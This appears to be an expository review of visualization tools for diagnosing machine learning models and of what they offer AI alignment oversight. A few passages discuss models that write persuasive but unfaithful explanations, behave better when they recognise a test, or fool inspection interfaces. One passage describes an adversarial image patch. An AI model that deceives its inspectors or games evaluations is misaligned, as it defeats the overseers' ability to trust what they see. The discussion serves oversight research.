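# Visualization research on machine learning diagnosis and what it offers AI alignment

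## What visual analytics for machine learning is, and what AI oversight asks of it

Visual analytics is a kind of data analysis in which a person reasons with interactive pictures while a computer does the counting, sorting and modelling. Under the standard definition, from VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010), it combines automated analysis with interactive visualization so that people can understand very large and complex data and make decisions about them. Early applications included climate records, credit card fraud and attacks on computer networks. From the mid-2010s on, visualization researchers increasingly applied these methods to machine learning models, building tools that help people construct, understand, diagnose or improve them. They call this field VIS4ML (visualization for machine learning).

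Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, face a task that looks much the same. They have to examine a model far too large to read line by line and judge whether something is wrong with it. VIS4ML researchers have done this for about ten years, mostly on smaller models and with different faults. It is still unclear how much of what they learned holds for the largest current models, and the answer varies by finding.

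### From an overview to single cases

Suppose a neural network reads handwritten digits and gets most of them right. An analyst who wants to understand its mistakes opens a screen with three panels. The left panel shows a table of counts, with the true digits down the side and the network's answers along the top, so each cell off the diagonal corresponds to one kind of mistake. The middle panel shows a projection, which is a two-dimensional map with one dot per image, where images that the network represents similarly lie close together. The right panel shows the images themselves.

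The analyst notices a high count of 3s classified as 5s and clicks that cell. Because the panels are linked, the click also shows those images on the right and marks them on the map, where most sit among the 5s. Some are 3s written so carelessly that a person might misread them too, and a few are clear 5s that somebody labelled as 3s. Careless handwriting may call for more training examples, while a wrong label only needs correcting.

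This analyst is invented, but the parts of the screen are real. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a map of this sort by Rauber and colleagues, which marks misclassified digits with triangles. Many of the triangles have neighbours from other classes, and one 3 was misclassified because it closely resembles some of the 5s. Ren and colleagues argued that several coordinated views complicate diagnosis, and built a tool called Squares that supports the whole diagnosis in one display. Each class starts as a compact stack and expands into one box per image, solid if the network classified the image correctly and striped if it didn't.

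In 1996, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman summed up the routine as overview first, then zoom and filter, then details on demand. His motto still describes the field well. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) reviewed 184 papers on VIS4ML tools from ten years of the field's main conference and found that 90.2% of the tools let the user select or focus on items, 66.3% give details on demand and 58.7% offer filters.

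VisMaster described a weakness in the motto in 2010. It is hard to draw an overview of a massive dataset that keeps the interesting patterns, and users who cannot see those patterns do not know where to zoom. The remedy was a longer motto, in which the computer first analyses the data and shows what is important, and the person then starts filtering. This is sensible and probably unavoidable at scale, but it means that an algorithm decides what counts as important before anyone looks at the data.

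### Where the research appears

The main venue is IEEE VIS, an annual conference. By its own account, it began in 1990 with a focus on what is now called scientific visualization (SciVis), such as pictures of physical data. A symposium on information visualization (InfoVis), for abstract data, joined it in 1995, and one on visual analytics (VAST) in 2005. The three ran as parallel tracks through 2020 and merged for the 2021 meeting, so older papers carry a track's name. Since the mid-2000s the conference has worked with the journal *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics*, which came to publish most of its papers, so a conference paper in this field is often also a journal paper.

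EuroVis and PacificVis are the other large conferences. IEEE PacificVis' *Common call for papers* for 2026 lists machine learning among the application domains of interest. Two further journals, *Computer Graphics Forum* and *IEEE Computer Graphics and Applications*, complete the list of venues that most surveys of VIS4ML search. AI researchers also visualize what networks do but publish elsewhere, so a survey of these venues misses much of their work.

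The IEEE VIS conference now lists "Visualization-Driven Model Development, Evaluation, and Oversight" as a topic under "Analytics & Decisions", one of its six submission areas. The topic ranges from cleaning training labels to monitoring deployed models. One of its example papers is about red teaming large language models, which means attacking them on purpose to find out how they fail.

### Two ways of dividing the work

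Liu and colleagues divided the field by the analyst's goal. In *understanding*, an expert tries to learn why a model behaves as it does or why two models differ. In *diagnosis*, the expert tries to find out why a training run failed to converge on a stable solution or ended in poor performance. In *refinement*, the expert uses this knowledge to make the model more accurate or robust.

A tool by Paiva and colleagues is an example of refinement. It arranges candidate training images along the branches of a tree. A user picked 43 of them, from the core of the tree and the tips of its branches, and a classifier trained on those 43 reached 97.43% accuracy. Liu and colleagues give no accuracy for 43 images picked at random, so it is hard to say how much the user's selection contributed.

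The other common division follows the order in which people build a model. In *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2020) sorted 259 papers by whether the tool is used before, during or after model building.

| Stage | Purpose of the tools | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Before model building | Improving the quality of the data | 31 |
| Before model building | Improving the features, the measured properties a model takes as input | 6 |
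| During model building | Understanding the model | 30 |
| During model building | Diagnosing errors in training | 19 |
| During model building | Steering the model towards better performance | 29 |
| After model building | Understanding results on static data | 43 |
| After model building | Understanding results on data that change over time | 101 |

More than half of the papers, 144 of 259, fall in the last stage. The users of tools in this stage are typically domain experts who read a model's output to learn about a subject such as traffic or social media, without seeing the model's inner workings. Only 19 papers are about diagnosis, so the VIS4ML literature on how people find faults in models is much smaller than the total suggests, though it also includes some of the 31 papers on data quality.

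The two schemes overlap because Yuan and colleagues put understanding, diagnosis and steering inside the middle stage. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) calls the division into understanding, diagnosis and refinement well recognized in the field. That description is fair, although Shixia Liu of Tsinghua University is an author of all three surveys.

### From a pattern on the screen to knowledge

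*Knowledge Generation Model for Visual Analytics* (Sacha, Stoffel and colleagues, 2014) is a widely used account of how analysts reason from interacting with a visualization to reaching a conclusion. The model places data, models and visualizations on the computer's side and three nested loops on the human side.

In the exploration loop, the analyst acts on the system and observes the result. Anything of interest is a *finding*, including the absence of a pattern the analyst expected. In the verification loop, the analyst interprets findings in terms of the actual problem, which turns them into *insights*, and compares them with a hypothesis. In the knowledge generation loop, the analyst decides whether the evidence for an insight is good enough to trust. If it is, the insight becomes *knowledge*, which Sacha and colleagues treat as justified belief. An insight that rests on weak evidence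 goes back to being a hypothesis.

In the digit example, the misread 3s that lie among the 5s are a finding. The insight that the network goes wrong on carelessly written 3s is still a guess. To test it, the analyst would have to collect new examples of carelessly written 3s and check whether the network misreads them more often than neat ones.

Tools support some parts of this process better than others. Sacha and colleagues found that Jigsaw, a system for exploring collections of documents, supported exploration well. But it had no built-in way to represent findings or hypotheses, so users who wanted to connect evidence to a claim had to arrange it by hand on a separate page. KNIME, a program for building data mining pipelines, had no explicit support for verification. Both are general-purpose systems from 2014, but the gap matters when reading VIS4ML papers because an analyst can reach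 an insight and think the work is done.

A second piece of theory, *VIS4ML* (Sacha, Kraus and colleagues, 2018), maps where a person can usefully look during the making of a model. It proposes an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things in a field and the relations between them. The ontology has four steps: preparing the data, preparing the learning (choosing features, a type of model and its settings), the learning itself, and evaluating the model. Within these steps, it separates automatic processes from those that take in human knowledge, output it, or do both.

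The ontology draws on 21 published tools. Sixteen of the papers aimed at understanding the model, 16 at judging its results, and only eight at examining the data. ActiVis, a tool by Kahng and colleagues for large neural networks, illustrates a path through the ontology. The analyst trains a network, opens a graph of its architecture, selects a node, and compares how its neurons respond to whole groups of test cases and to single ones. Some neurons may never respond, or may respond to every class alike. The analyst then goes back to change the network's design or training settings.

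Sacha and colleagues tested the ontology in practice with a doctoral student whose handwriting recognizer performed poorly. They drew his workflow as a path through the ontology, and he then added visualizations at the workflow's critical points and found problems to fix. They conclude that his workflow became more effective, but they give no error rates from before and after. Most VIS4ML papers rest on this kind of evidence, a case report describing how one or a few people used a tool.

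The change to the ontology most relevant to oversight came later, when Xing and colleagues kept its four steps and added two for models already in use, including evaluation by a third party. Before that, the scheme had no separate step for an outsider judging a finished model. Most papers in their survey (64.1%) still deal only with development, while 20.1% deal only with deployment and 15.8% with both.

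### What alignment researchers need people to do

Three practices in alignment depend on human judgement of a model. The oldest is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which developers use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works well for qualities that people can recognize at a glance, but it also rewards whatever makes an answer look better than it is, because the chatbot learns from whatever raters approve, including errors.

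*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check unaided. A rater can tell a polite answer from a rude one but may not be able to find a flaw in ten thousand lines of code. Proposed methods include having a second AI criticize the first one's work, having two AIs debate before a human judge, and splitting a task into pieces small enough to check.

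*Alignment auditing* means investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviours, such as flattering users or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Auditors may have black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box tools, which read or change its internals. The auditor can be a person or an investigator agent, which is an AI that uses the tools on its own.

Parts of VIS4ML resemble these practices. LabelInspect, one of the tools in Yuan and colleagues' survey, helps experts clean up labels from crowd workers. Its three linked views show the classes that workers confuse, the individual items and the workers. After the expert settles some doubtful cases, the tool recommends more items and workers to check. Anyone who trains a model on the preferences of hired raters must also decide which raters to trust. The comparison is limited because a preference between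 two essays may have no right answer, whereas an image usually has a right label.

### Five questions about transfer

Whether a finding from this literature carries over to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, depends on five questions. Few studies help answer all five. Interviews with data scientists, for instance, provide a lot of evidence about who does the inspecting but little about whether their conclusions were correct. Each later section therefore applies only the questions its evidence can help answer.

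Results about experts who know their network well might not hold for the people and agents who inspect models in AI oversight. Liu and colleagues write mainly about machine learning experts, often people trying to improve their own model, and occasionally about business professionals. An outside auditor lacks the builder's knowledge of what went into the model. A hired rater may have a few minutes per answer and no training in machine learning, and an investigator agent does not look at pictures the way a person does.

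Diagnosis in VIS4ML usually starts from a symptom, such as a failed training run or low accuracy, and the analyst looks for the cause. Alignment auditors often have no symptom to start from. A model can score well on every test and still flatter its users, or misbehave only in rare circumstances, so the auditor first has to find out whether anything is wrong. Some faults matter in both fields, including wrong labels and reliance on accidental cues in the data.

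The most familiar difficulty is whether *the method copes with the size of the model and of its output*. According to Liu and colleagues, diagrams that draw every neuron become cluttered beyond several dozen neurons. Their tool CNNVis handled thousands of neurons and millions of connections by grouping similar neurons, showing one representative for each group and bundling the lines between them. Frontier models are several orders of magnitude larger, and every round of grouping hides more from the viewer. Output has grown too. A digit reader gives one of ten answers, so its results fit in a small table, but a language model writes pages of text or acts for hours as an agent, which a table of that size can't summarize. By Xing and colleagues' count, 19.6% of the papers deal with large language models or the transformer architecture behind them, so researchers have some direct experience with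 them, but it is limited.

A misread digit can be checked against its true label, but a statement such as "this neuron detects wheels" or "the model is hiding something" has no label to check against, and an inspector who is sure of it may be wrong. Interactive tools make this worse in one respect, because users can keep adjusting the view until they see something they like. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2020) reports a questionnaire of 27 people with machine learning experience. The responses included the concern that steering a model through visualization might tempt users to "fish" for the results they want. One way to get a checkable answer is to deliberately train a known flaw into a model and see whether inspectors find it.

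Visualization research offers the least basis for answering the remaining question, which is whether the model itself could shape what the inspector sees. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues raise a related concern when they ask what guarantees that analysts "will not be deceived by false (or unclear) results", but the deception they have in mind comes from uncertainty in the data and the analysis. They sort the reasons for distrust into five levels, from the raw data through the learning method to the user's own expectations, and none of the levels covers a model that has learned what its inspectors like to see. That omission is harmless for a digit reader, because the network can affect the panels only by reading digits. A language model, however, can write the explanation that the inspector reads. If its training rewarded answers that people approve of, the explanation may be persuasive whether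 or not it is faithful, meaning true to what the model computes. A capable model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better during the test. Training that favours good-looking output is enough to produce both effects, even if the model has no plan to deceive.

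## How visualization and AI interpretability research influenced each other

Visual analytics researchers used machine learning as a tool long before they studied it. The field's first research agenda was *Illuminating the Path*, a book that Jim Thomas and Kristin Cook edited in 2005 for a visualization centre of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Automating the Path* (Elmqvist and Klokmose, 2025) describes machine learning as part of the field from the start, with methods for clustering, classification and dimension reduction becoming core components of many of its systems. These methods helped analysts understand data, and the algorithms themselves were rarely what they were studying.

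Tools for examining machine learning models came partly from research on human-computer interaction (HCI). *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) cites three papers from CHI, the main HCI conference. Kapoor and colleagues presented a way to steer a classifier interactively in 2010, Amershi and colleagues redesigned performance analysis in a tool called ModelTracker in 2015, and Krause and colleagues published a tool for inspecting the predictions of black-box models in 2016. A small decision tree is already a diagram in which a person can follow a case from the root to a leaf, so decision trees were easier to examine than deep networks, which have no such diagram.

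### Two groups start looking at neural networks

When deep learning became dominant, machine learning researchers and visualization researchers both began visualizing neural networks. Machine learning researchers developed *feature visualization*, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, and *attribution*, which estimates how much each part of the input or the network contributed to the output. Visualization researchers built interactive systems, including LSTMVis, for networks that read sequences, and ActiVis, the tool for large networks described earlier. Both appeared in the January 2018 issue of the visualization field's main journal, along with a paper by Bilal and colleagues on whether image classifiers learn a hierarchy of classes.

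Olah and colleagues thought that machine learning researchers had powerful methods but studied them in isolation and neglected the interfaces. They thought HCI researchers had begun to build rich interfaces but had "not yet engaged deeply" with the methods. They tried to combine the methods and interfaces in their article, which they published in a journal designed for that kind of work.

### Distill and its two best-known interfaces

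Distill was an online machine learning journal, dated 2016–2021 on its home page. The launch announcement on Y Combinator's blog described articles that would combine explanation, code, data and interactive visualizations so that readers could work with a model directly. A little over a year after the formal launch, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper.

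*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the format to examine a network that labels a photograph "Labrador retriever". At each position in the image, every detector in a layer of the network has an activation, a number for how strongly it fires. Olah and colleagues replace these numbers with feature visualizations, so the reader sees a picture of a floppy ear instead of an index and a value. They call this a semantic dictionary. Attribution then estimates how much the floppy-ear detector contributed to the network's answer. The estimate is the detector's activation *a* multiplied by the rate at which the output score *y* changes with it, or *a* × ∂*y*/∂*a*.

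A layer has tens of thousands of neurons, too many to show. Olah and colleagues therefore use matrix factorization, a way of splitting a large table into a few recurring patterns, to group neurons that fire together. The groups apply to only one image and must be recomputed for each new image. Any grouping also discards information, so the designer has to choose whether to preserve what the network detected or what caused its answer.

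According to the credits in Olah and colleagues' article, Alexander Mordvintsev made the first demonstrations in 2015, and Chris Olah generalized them and added attribution. Arvind Satyanarayan, a visualization researcher, built most of the final interfaces and, with Olah, developed a grammar that describes each interface as a combination of parts. MIT's visualization group lists the article among its publications. The acknowledgements thank visualization researchers Jeff Heer and Martin Wattenberg for feedback, and Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others for conversations about interpretability and safety.

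Olah and colleagues also discuss safety. They suggest that people could give feedback on how a model reaches a decision as well as on the decision, and so train it to be right for the right reasons. But they warn that such training optimizes the model to look good in the interface, which "may lead to the model fooling us". Their 2018 article on interface design raises a possibility that the VIS4ML surveys left out, though it offers no remedy. They call their interfaces speculative and acknowledge that some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, and that many attribution methods are unreliable. Other researchers later ran controlled tests of whether feature visualization helps people.

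*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and colleagues, gives an overview of a whole layer, whereas earlier feature visualization showed one neuron or one image at a time. Carter and colleagues ran a million images through an image classifier and kept the activations at one random position in each. They projected these into two dimensions with a method called UMAP, laid a grid over the projection, averaged the activations in each cell and generated a picture for each average. In the resulting zoomable map, the pictures change gradually from animal heads to fur, then legs, then sand and water.

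The atlas also led to a testable prediction. On a map comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", one of the pictures on the shark side resembled the stitching on a baseball. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified it as a great white shark. They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the network's answer changed to the intended class in about two out of five cases. Choosing the best corner and size for each patch raised this to about half. Few interpretability articles of the time checked a visual impression so directly. Carter and colleagues say, however, that some comparisons yielded no working patch and that automated attacks are far more effective.

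Carter and colleagues are equally open about the map's weaknesses. Its layout depends on the projection settings, and a badly chosen grid size can hide important features in the averages. Atlases of two slightly different models cannot usefully be compared, so they are a poor tool for finding out what a round of training changed. They also tried standard clustering methods and rejected them partly because the results were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". That is a reasonable way to choose a display, but a picture that is easier to interpret isn't necessarily more faithful to the model.

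### Why Distill paused, and what followed it

In July 2021 the editors of *Distill* announced a one-year break that became indefinite. *Distill Hiatus* (2021) explains the decision mostly in terms of the labour of editing. Volunteer editors had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping with diagrams and prose, and several burned out. They were also mentoring authors whose papers they might later have to reject. Few people had both the scientific and the design skills, so many articles came from the editors themselves, which critics took for self-promotion.

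The editors had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose. They had hoped that a formal venue would earn interactive work academic credit and so encourage more of it. They concluded that open-minded institutions valued good articles wherever they appeared, that conservative ones were not swayed by a formal venue, and that the main obstacle to more interactive work was the effort each article took. They advised authors to publish on their own websites or try venues such as VISxAI, an IEEE VIS workshop on visual explanations of AI.

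In the Circuits thread, a series published in Distill from March 2020 to April 2021, OpenAI researchers tried to work out what neurons compute from the weights that connect them. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term *mechanistic interpretability* to Olah, who first used it publicly in this series. Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and continued this work on a separate website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes interactive articles about language models. In its first year, they defined their work as reverse engineering and compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Later articles introduced attribution graphs, which show how internal features lead to an output.

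Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg were known for their work in information visualization before they turned to neural networks at Google. With Been Kim and others, they wrote the 2017 paper on TCAV, a method for measuring how much a human concept matters to a classification. Olah and colleagues cite it as closely related to their own work. In 2021 Viégas and Wattenberg co-wrote *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which Saphra and Wiegreffe cite as evidence that single neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts. Wattenberg later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research.

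### The charge of isolation

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve posts on alignment research forums. In the fifth, *EIS V*, he accuses interpretability researchers in AI safety of isolating themselves from the wider field and giving new names to old ideas. He reports hearing senior people advise newcomers to start projects rather than spend much time reading the literature.

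The most detailed example is the term *polysemanticity*, which Olah and others used for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. They used *superposition* for the related idea that a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons. Casper points out that machine learning researchers had studied much the same problem under the name *entanglement* since at least 2012, and that Arora and colleagues had already applied "polysemous" and "superposition" to word representations in 2016. Another example is a 2022 method that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether it will say something false. Casper classes it as a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, and says the paper ignored earlier work on probes.

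Casper also counts 21 subsections on interpretability methods in a 2022 survey he co-wrote, and says safety researchers contributed a significant part of the work in only four. This shows that the safety community worked on a narrow range of topics, at least as the survey divides them, but it does not measure how much those researchers read or cited.

Readers disagreed with Casper in the comments. One thought it possible but far from obvious that mechanistic interpretability amounts to writing programs that explain a network, as Casper argues, and called "reinventing" far too strong a word. Another said that reframing an old idea can be productive, and a third that deception in AI is fuzzier than the planted triggers Casper compares it to. One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network, said that the team knew the earlier work in question and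 considered its own importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. That reply partly concedes Casper's point, because readers of a paper without the citation can't tell whether the team knew the earlier work, and they miss the connection either way.

Saphra and Wiegreffe make a similar argument about natural language processing (NLP), where researchers had been analysing neural language models since at least 2016. They call the split between these researchers and the mechanistic interpretability community a historical accident. Olah coined "mechanistic" to distinguish circuit analysis, which was new to computer vision, from the heatmaps of important pixels that dominated interpretability in that field. When proponents of circuit analysis turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers were already studying neurons, attention patterns and probes. Until mid-2023 the proponents mostly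 published on blogs and forums, so many NLP researchers did not know about their work.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's example of a lost origin is *activation patching*, in which a researcher replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another input and observes how the output changes. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited it to a 2022 paper, although two groups had used it in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with much of the field's popularity and with going beyond earlier studies in their work on induction heads, components that together let a model continue a repeated pattern. That work explained how pairs of components interact. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) records the main defence, that detailed mechanistic explanations give a deeper view of a model's behaviour than earlier methods did.

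The separation has since narrowed. Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with several of the people his posts were about. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts mentioned a meeting for academic and industry researchers that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire were organizing together.

Casper's examples come from machine learning, and Saphra and Wiegreffe write about NLP, so none of this criticism is about visualization. Neither work counts citations between visualization and interpretability research, so the evidence for contact between those two fields consists of individual cases. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* cites three papers from the main visualization journal among its 39 references, while the activation atlas article cites none among its 32. Two reference lists are far too few to estimate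 how much researchers in either field read the other's work.

### Visualization and interface researchers take up alignment

By 2023 some interface researchers were using the vocabulary of alignment. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) start from a change in how people use computers. Users of ordinary software choose each operation, whereas users of generative AI describe the result they want and leave the steps to the system. The paper divides this interaction into three stages and defines a kind of alignment for each.

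*Specification alignment* means agreeing on what the AI should do. If a user asks a coding assistant for a to-do app, the assistant might first state which language it will use and which features it will include. *Process alignment* means giving the user some control over how the AI does the work, such as which code libraries it uses. *Evaluation alignment* means helping the user check and understand the result, perhaps by adding comments to the code or running it in a protected environment. Terry and colleagues distinguish verifying an output from understanding it, and consider understanding a much harder requirement.

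They also describe a *surrogate process*, a simplified version of what the AI did that the user can read and edit. In a spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues, a model writes code, which the tool translates into plain-language steps. The user edits the steps, and the model writes new code from them. Participants in a user study found the steps useful for understanding and debugging the code. The translation follows fixed rules, so the model cannot misdescribe its code, as it could if it wrote the surrogate itself.

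Evaluation alignment is close to scalable oversight, but the two make different assumptions about the AI. Terry and colleagues explicitly exclude AI safety, deceptive AI and the exploitation of badly specified goals from their scope. Their framework can therefore help a designer make honest output easier to check, but it is not enough for an auditor who suspects that the output is misleading.

Others have since built on the scheme. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) uses it to argue that a model can score well on truthfulness and still fail evaluation alignment if its users can't verify the answers. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, proposes a framework for the interfaces that collect human feedback. "Alignment" also has a looser sense. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*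 (2026), it means that a language model prefers the same charts as people, so a keyword search for "alignment" in visualization papers will also find work that has little to do with oversight.

Elmqvist and Klokmose's 2025 agenda is for human-centred AI, which extends people's abilities and leaves them in control. They combine four ways AI can help (amplifying, augmenting, empowering and enhancing) with four phases of analysis (preparing data, exploring it, organizing insights and reporting). Most of the 16 combinations concern AI that assists an analyst, for example by recommending charts. They also warn that the AI may suggest patterns that are only noise, steer every analyst towards the same charts, or lead analysts to accept its suggestions uncritically. An auditor who relies on an AI assistant runs the same risks.

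Elmqvist and Klokmose discuss oversight only briefly in the agenda. They expect visualization to become more important for human oversight as AI grows more complex. They also believe that interactive pictures are the best route to explainable AI, but they do not compare pictures with written explanations or automated checks.

The conference programme, IEEE VIS's *VIS Full Papers* (2025), lists six papers in a session called "VA for AI". One presents ConceptViz, a tool for exploring concepts inside large language models, and two are about the quality of training labels. Another session of six, "Explanation, Exploration, and Model Configuration", has two papers on models that combine vision and language, one on random forests (large collections of decision trees) and one on trust in biased models. No title in either session mentions alignment, auditing, deception or agents. Titles are limited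 evidence, but these suggest that researchers have added language models to the older subjects of labels, classifiers and trees.

Work on agents has also started to appear. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) presents a visual analytics system for people who supervise AI that does research on its own. Most monitoring tools show how well a model performs or trace a single run. AIMC uses all the papers and other results the AI has produced as evidence of how its behaviour changes over time, and helps experts decide which of them to review first.

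## Case reports of experts inspecting the inside of a model

A neural network contains only numbers. Training sets the weights, and the network computes new activations for every input. Nobody can read millions of these numbers, so researchers have built tools that summarize them and draw the summary for an expert to inspect. The better case reports also describe what the expert changed in response to a finding and whether the change helped.

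### CNNVis and a training run that got stuck

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, a tool for inspecting image classifiers. The team developed it over twelve months with six deep learning researchers, three of whom co-wrote the paper. CNNVis passes the training images through the network and averages each neuron's activation for each class of image, so with ten classes every neuron gets a list of ten numbers. It then groups neurons with similar lists, on the assumption that they play similar roles.

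The screen shows each group of neurons as a rectangle filled with the pieces of training images that activate them most strongly. The analyst can switch to a coloured table with one row per neuron and one column per class. Lines between the groups show the weights that connect them, green for positive and red for negative. The analyst can also recolour the lines to show other quantities, such as how much the weights are changing during training.

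One of the six researchers, whom Liu and colleagues call E3, was working on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. He had replaced its output function and its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, and training then got stuck at a loss of about 2.0. In CNNVis he first coloured the lines by relative change. He could barely see them outside the top two layers, so the weights there had almost stopped changing. He then coloured the lines by weight and found that nearly all the weights were negative. In the table he found whole groups of neurons with zero activation on every class, and the share of such neurons was larger in higher layers.

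Together these observations explain the failure. Neurons in this network pass their input through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each convolutional layer therefore receives only zeros and positive numbers from the layer below. If it multiplies them by mostly negative weights, the results are mostly negative, and ReLU turns them into zeros. Training does not update the weights of a neuron that outputs zero, so the weights stay negative and the network cannot recover.

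E3 added batch normalization, a step that rescales values inside the network, before each ReLU. The repaired network had an error of 9.43%, compared with about 11.3% for the classifier he started from. He said he had earlier spent a long time printing debugging values and had given up.

This case report is more convincing than most because the fault was real, the explanation follows from the arithmetic of ReLU, and training worked after the repair. However, the lower error is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it looks, because batch normalization was already a general remedy for slow or stuck training, and E3 might have tried it without knowing the cause. Checking whether the zeros disappeared from the repaired network would have tested the diagnosis directly, but Liu and colleagues do not report this.

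Another of the six, E2, compared versions of the same classifier. One version had twice as many convolutional layers and a higher error, 14.77%. E2 noticed that almost all the weights in several consecutive layers were positive. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so those layers together act almost like a single linear function, and E2 concluded that some of them were redundant. In a version with four times as many neurons per layer, he found several neurons that detected almost the same thing. Both explanations are plausible, but E2 was explaining error rates that had already been measured. Liu and colleagues don't report that he removed the suspect layers or neurons and retrained the network.

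### LSTMVis and the hidden states of a text model

Text models of the time posed a different problem because their internal state changes with every word. An LSTM, then a standard network for text, reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a few hundred numbers, called hidden states, after each word. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) introduced a tool for finding out what these hidden states represent.

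LSTMVis plots the value of each hidden state as a line across the sentence. The user marks a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool collects the hidden states that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches the dataset for other stretches of text in which many of the same states are high, and lists the 50 best matches. The user can colour the matches by part of speech or any other annotation. If the matches share a feature with the marked phrase, the hidden states may be tracking that feature.

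Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a network with 650 hidden states that they had trained only to predict the next word in newspaper text. When they marked "a very marked improvement", all the matches shown in their paper were noun phrases, although these began with different words. Marking "has invited" produced verb phrases. The network had apparently learned to distinguish noun phrases from verb phrases.

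They say that the tool "cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis", and they tested the hypothesis by other means. For every noun and verb phrase in an annotated part of the text, they computed which hidden states were high, then projected the results onto a plane. The noun phrases and verb phrases fell into largely separate regions. This is much better evidence than a list of 50 matches, because it covers every annotated phrase, not only those that resemble one example. It shows that the hidden states contain the distinction, but not that the network uses it to predict the next word. Testing that would require changing the states and observing the predictions.

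A genomics researcher who heard of the tool after its release used it to debug a model that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. He noticed that one layer used very few of its states and that another had artifacts from a badly aligned component. Strobelt and colleagues write that these observations informed his later experiments, but give no results from those experiments. They also logged visits to the tool's website for 300 days. About 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the datasets from the introductory video.

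Two negative results from the project matter for later tools. Strobelt and colleagues tried displays that start from an overview, as Shneiderman's motto recommends, but projections and summary statistics revealed little on large datasets, so LSTMVis starts from a phrase. They also found that a single hidden state in a text model rarely has a clear meaning, apart from a few that track quotes, brackets or commas.

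### Sparse autoencoders and ConceptViz

Language models have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It takes the model's activations at one layer, a vector *x*, and computes a much longer vector

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*),

where training sets the matrix *W* and the offset *b*. Each entry of *f* is called a feature. The SAE then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

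*x̂* = *Vf* + *c*,

with a second matrix *V* and offset *c*. Training rewards the SAE for making *x̂* close to *x* and penalizes it for using many features at once. In practice fewer than 1% of the features are typically active on any one input. If only features 12 and 907 are active, with values 3 and 0.5, the reconstruction is 3*v*₁₂ + 0.5*v*₉₀₇ + *c*, where *v*₁₂ and *v*₉₀₇ are columns of *V*. The hope is that each column stands for one concept, so that the sum reads as a short list of what the model is representing.

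The features come without names. To name one, a researcher collects text passages that activate it and looks for what they share. A feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" probably relates to mathematics. Because an SAE has thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model read the passages and write the explanation.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts from such explanations. It uses SAEs for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and explanations from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The user types a concept, and ConceptViz ranks the layers by how many of their features have explanations with a similar meaning. When the user chooses a layer, a map shows its features, with a red pin for the query. For each feature, a chart plots how strongly each passage activates it against how closely the passage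 matches the explanation. If the explanation is good, the passages lie near the diagonal.

In one scenario, a user searched for "plant" and chose feature 983 in the fourth layer, whose explanation was "references to plants and plant-related topics". One passage, which used "plant" to mean a factory, lay far from the diagonal because it activated the feature strongly but had little to do with the explanation. The user concluded that the feature mainly recognizes the word and also associates it with botany.

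To test the feature's effect, the user *steered* the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's column of *V* to the model's activations while it writes. The prompt was about walking into a beautiful garden. The model wrote more about plants when the user turned the feature up, and shifted to surroundings and feelings when the user turned it down. This is an advantage over LSTMVis, because the user changed the model's internal activity and saw its output change. But a garden prompt cannot show whether the feature represents the word or only its botanical meaning. A prompt about industry might have shown this, because turning up the feature could have produced either factories or flowers. The scenario also relies on reading a few completions, with no count of how often the effect occurred.

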